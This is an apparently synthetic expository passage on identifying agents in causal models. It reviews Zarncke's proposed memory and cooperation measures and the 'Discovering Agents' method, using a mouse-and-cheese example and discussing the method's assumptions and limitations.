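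He also proposes measures that the code does not yet include. An internal variable would count as memory if its earlier values help predict the agent's next internal state, given the present values of the agent's other variables. He warns, however, that any slowly changing variable can look like memory. One could infer an agent's goals from its behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the rewards that best explain its actions.

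For cooperation between two agents, he defines an index

κ = b p ρ / c

where b is the benefit to one agent per bit it learns about the other's action, c is the cost to the other per bit disclosed, p is the probability that a cooperative act reaches the first agent's sensors, and ρ is the mutual information between the two. Cooperation should be favoured when κ is above 1, by analogy with a biological rule about helping relatives. But b and c are both rates per bit, so their units cancel, while ρ has a unit. An index of 1.2 in bits is therefore 0.83 in nats, and the verdict changes with the unit. The index would need a dimensionless ρ before a threshold of 1 could mean anything.

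### Finding agents by intervening

People often find out whether something is an agent by prodding it to see how it reacts. Zarncke considers this promising but left it out of his project. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) had already built a formal method on the idea. Their paper, *Discovering Agents*, defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. For example, a company would change its prices if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

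Their simplest example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right (D). The ice is slippery, so its position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and the mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese. The model also has three mechanism variables, which specify how each of these ordinary variables depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the value of p, the mechanism of U is the value of q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's way of choosing. The table shows the mouse's chance of getting the cheese as p and q change.

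| p | q | Chance if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |

If the mouse has time to learn about each change, the way it chooses responds to both p and q. Kenton and colleagues then separate what the mouse wants from what is merely useful to it. The mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so position is only a means. The mouse responds to the location of the cheese for its own sake, and would stop if its choice had no effect on anything. The algorithm therefore labels D as a decision and U as a utility. It finds no agents in a chain where X causes Y and Y causes Z but no mechanism responds to any other.

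The basic procedure for finding which variables influence which is to hold all but two variables fixed, change one of the two and check whether the other responds. The mouse model has six variables and so 30 ordered pairs. If every variable had two possible settings, ruling out an influence within one pair could require checking all 16 combinations of the other four, or up to 480 checks across all pairs. For 20 ordinary variables and their mechanisms, the maximum would be about 4 × 10¹⁴ checks. Kenton and colleagues mention faster procedures that rely on further assumptions.

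The method provably recovers the correct decisions, utilities and agents if the agents always respond optimally, know about every change, and meet some further conditions. These are strong assumptions for a real animal or AI system. The procedure also has to set decisions directly, which is easy in a simulation. With people, it would mean overriding their choices, the kind of thing a boundary rule would forbid.

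*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* nevertheless suggests that an AI system might use this kind of causal discovery to find people's blankets. But the method only identifies decisions, the utilities they serve and which of them belong together. In the mouse example, it identifies the choice and the cheese, but not where the mouse's body ends.

Whether something counts as an agent also depends on how much of its history one includes. An existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if its heater started cooling the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and count the training process as an agent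 but generally not the frozen system it produces.

Like Zarncke's algorithm, the method can merge agents that belong together in some respects. In one example, a person and a robot assistant share the same utility, but only the person can observe the person's preferences. The method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error, caused by the example breaking one of the assumptions behind their proof, and hope to correct it in future work.

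The method cannot start from unlabelled data, because it requires a list of variables and a way to measure and change each of them. Which variables it labels as decisions or utilities depends on that list. If the real utility is missing, the method labels its causes as utilities, and if a real decision is missing, it labels the decision's effects as decisions. Kenton and colleagues show a similar effect in a learning system where an actor chooses actions on the advice of a critic, which tries to predict the reward. The method finds two agents when every variable is included, but a single agent that pursues the reward when the list is shorter.
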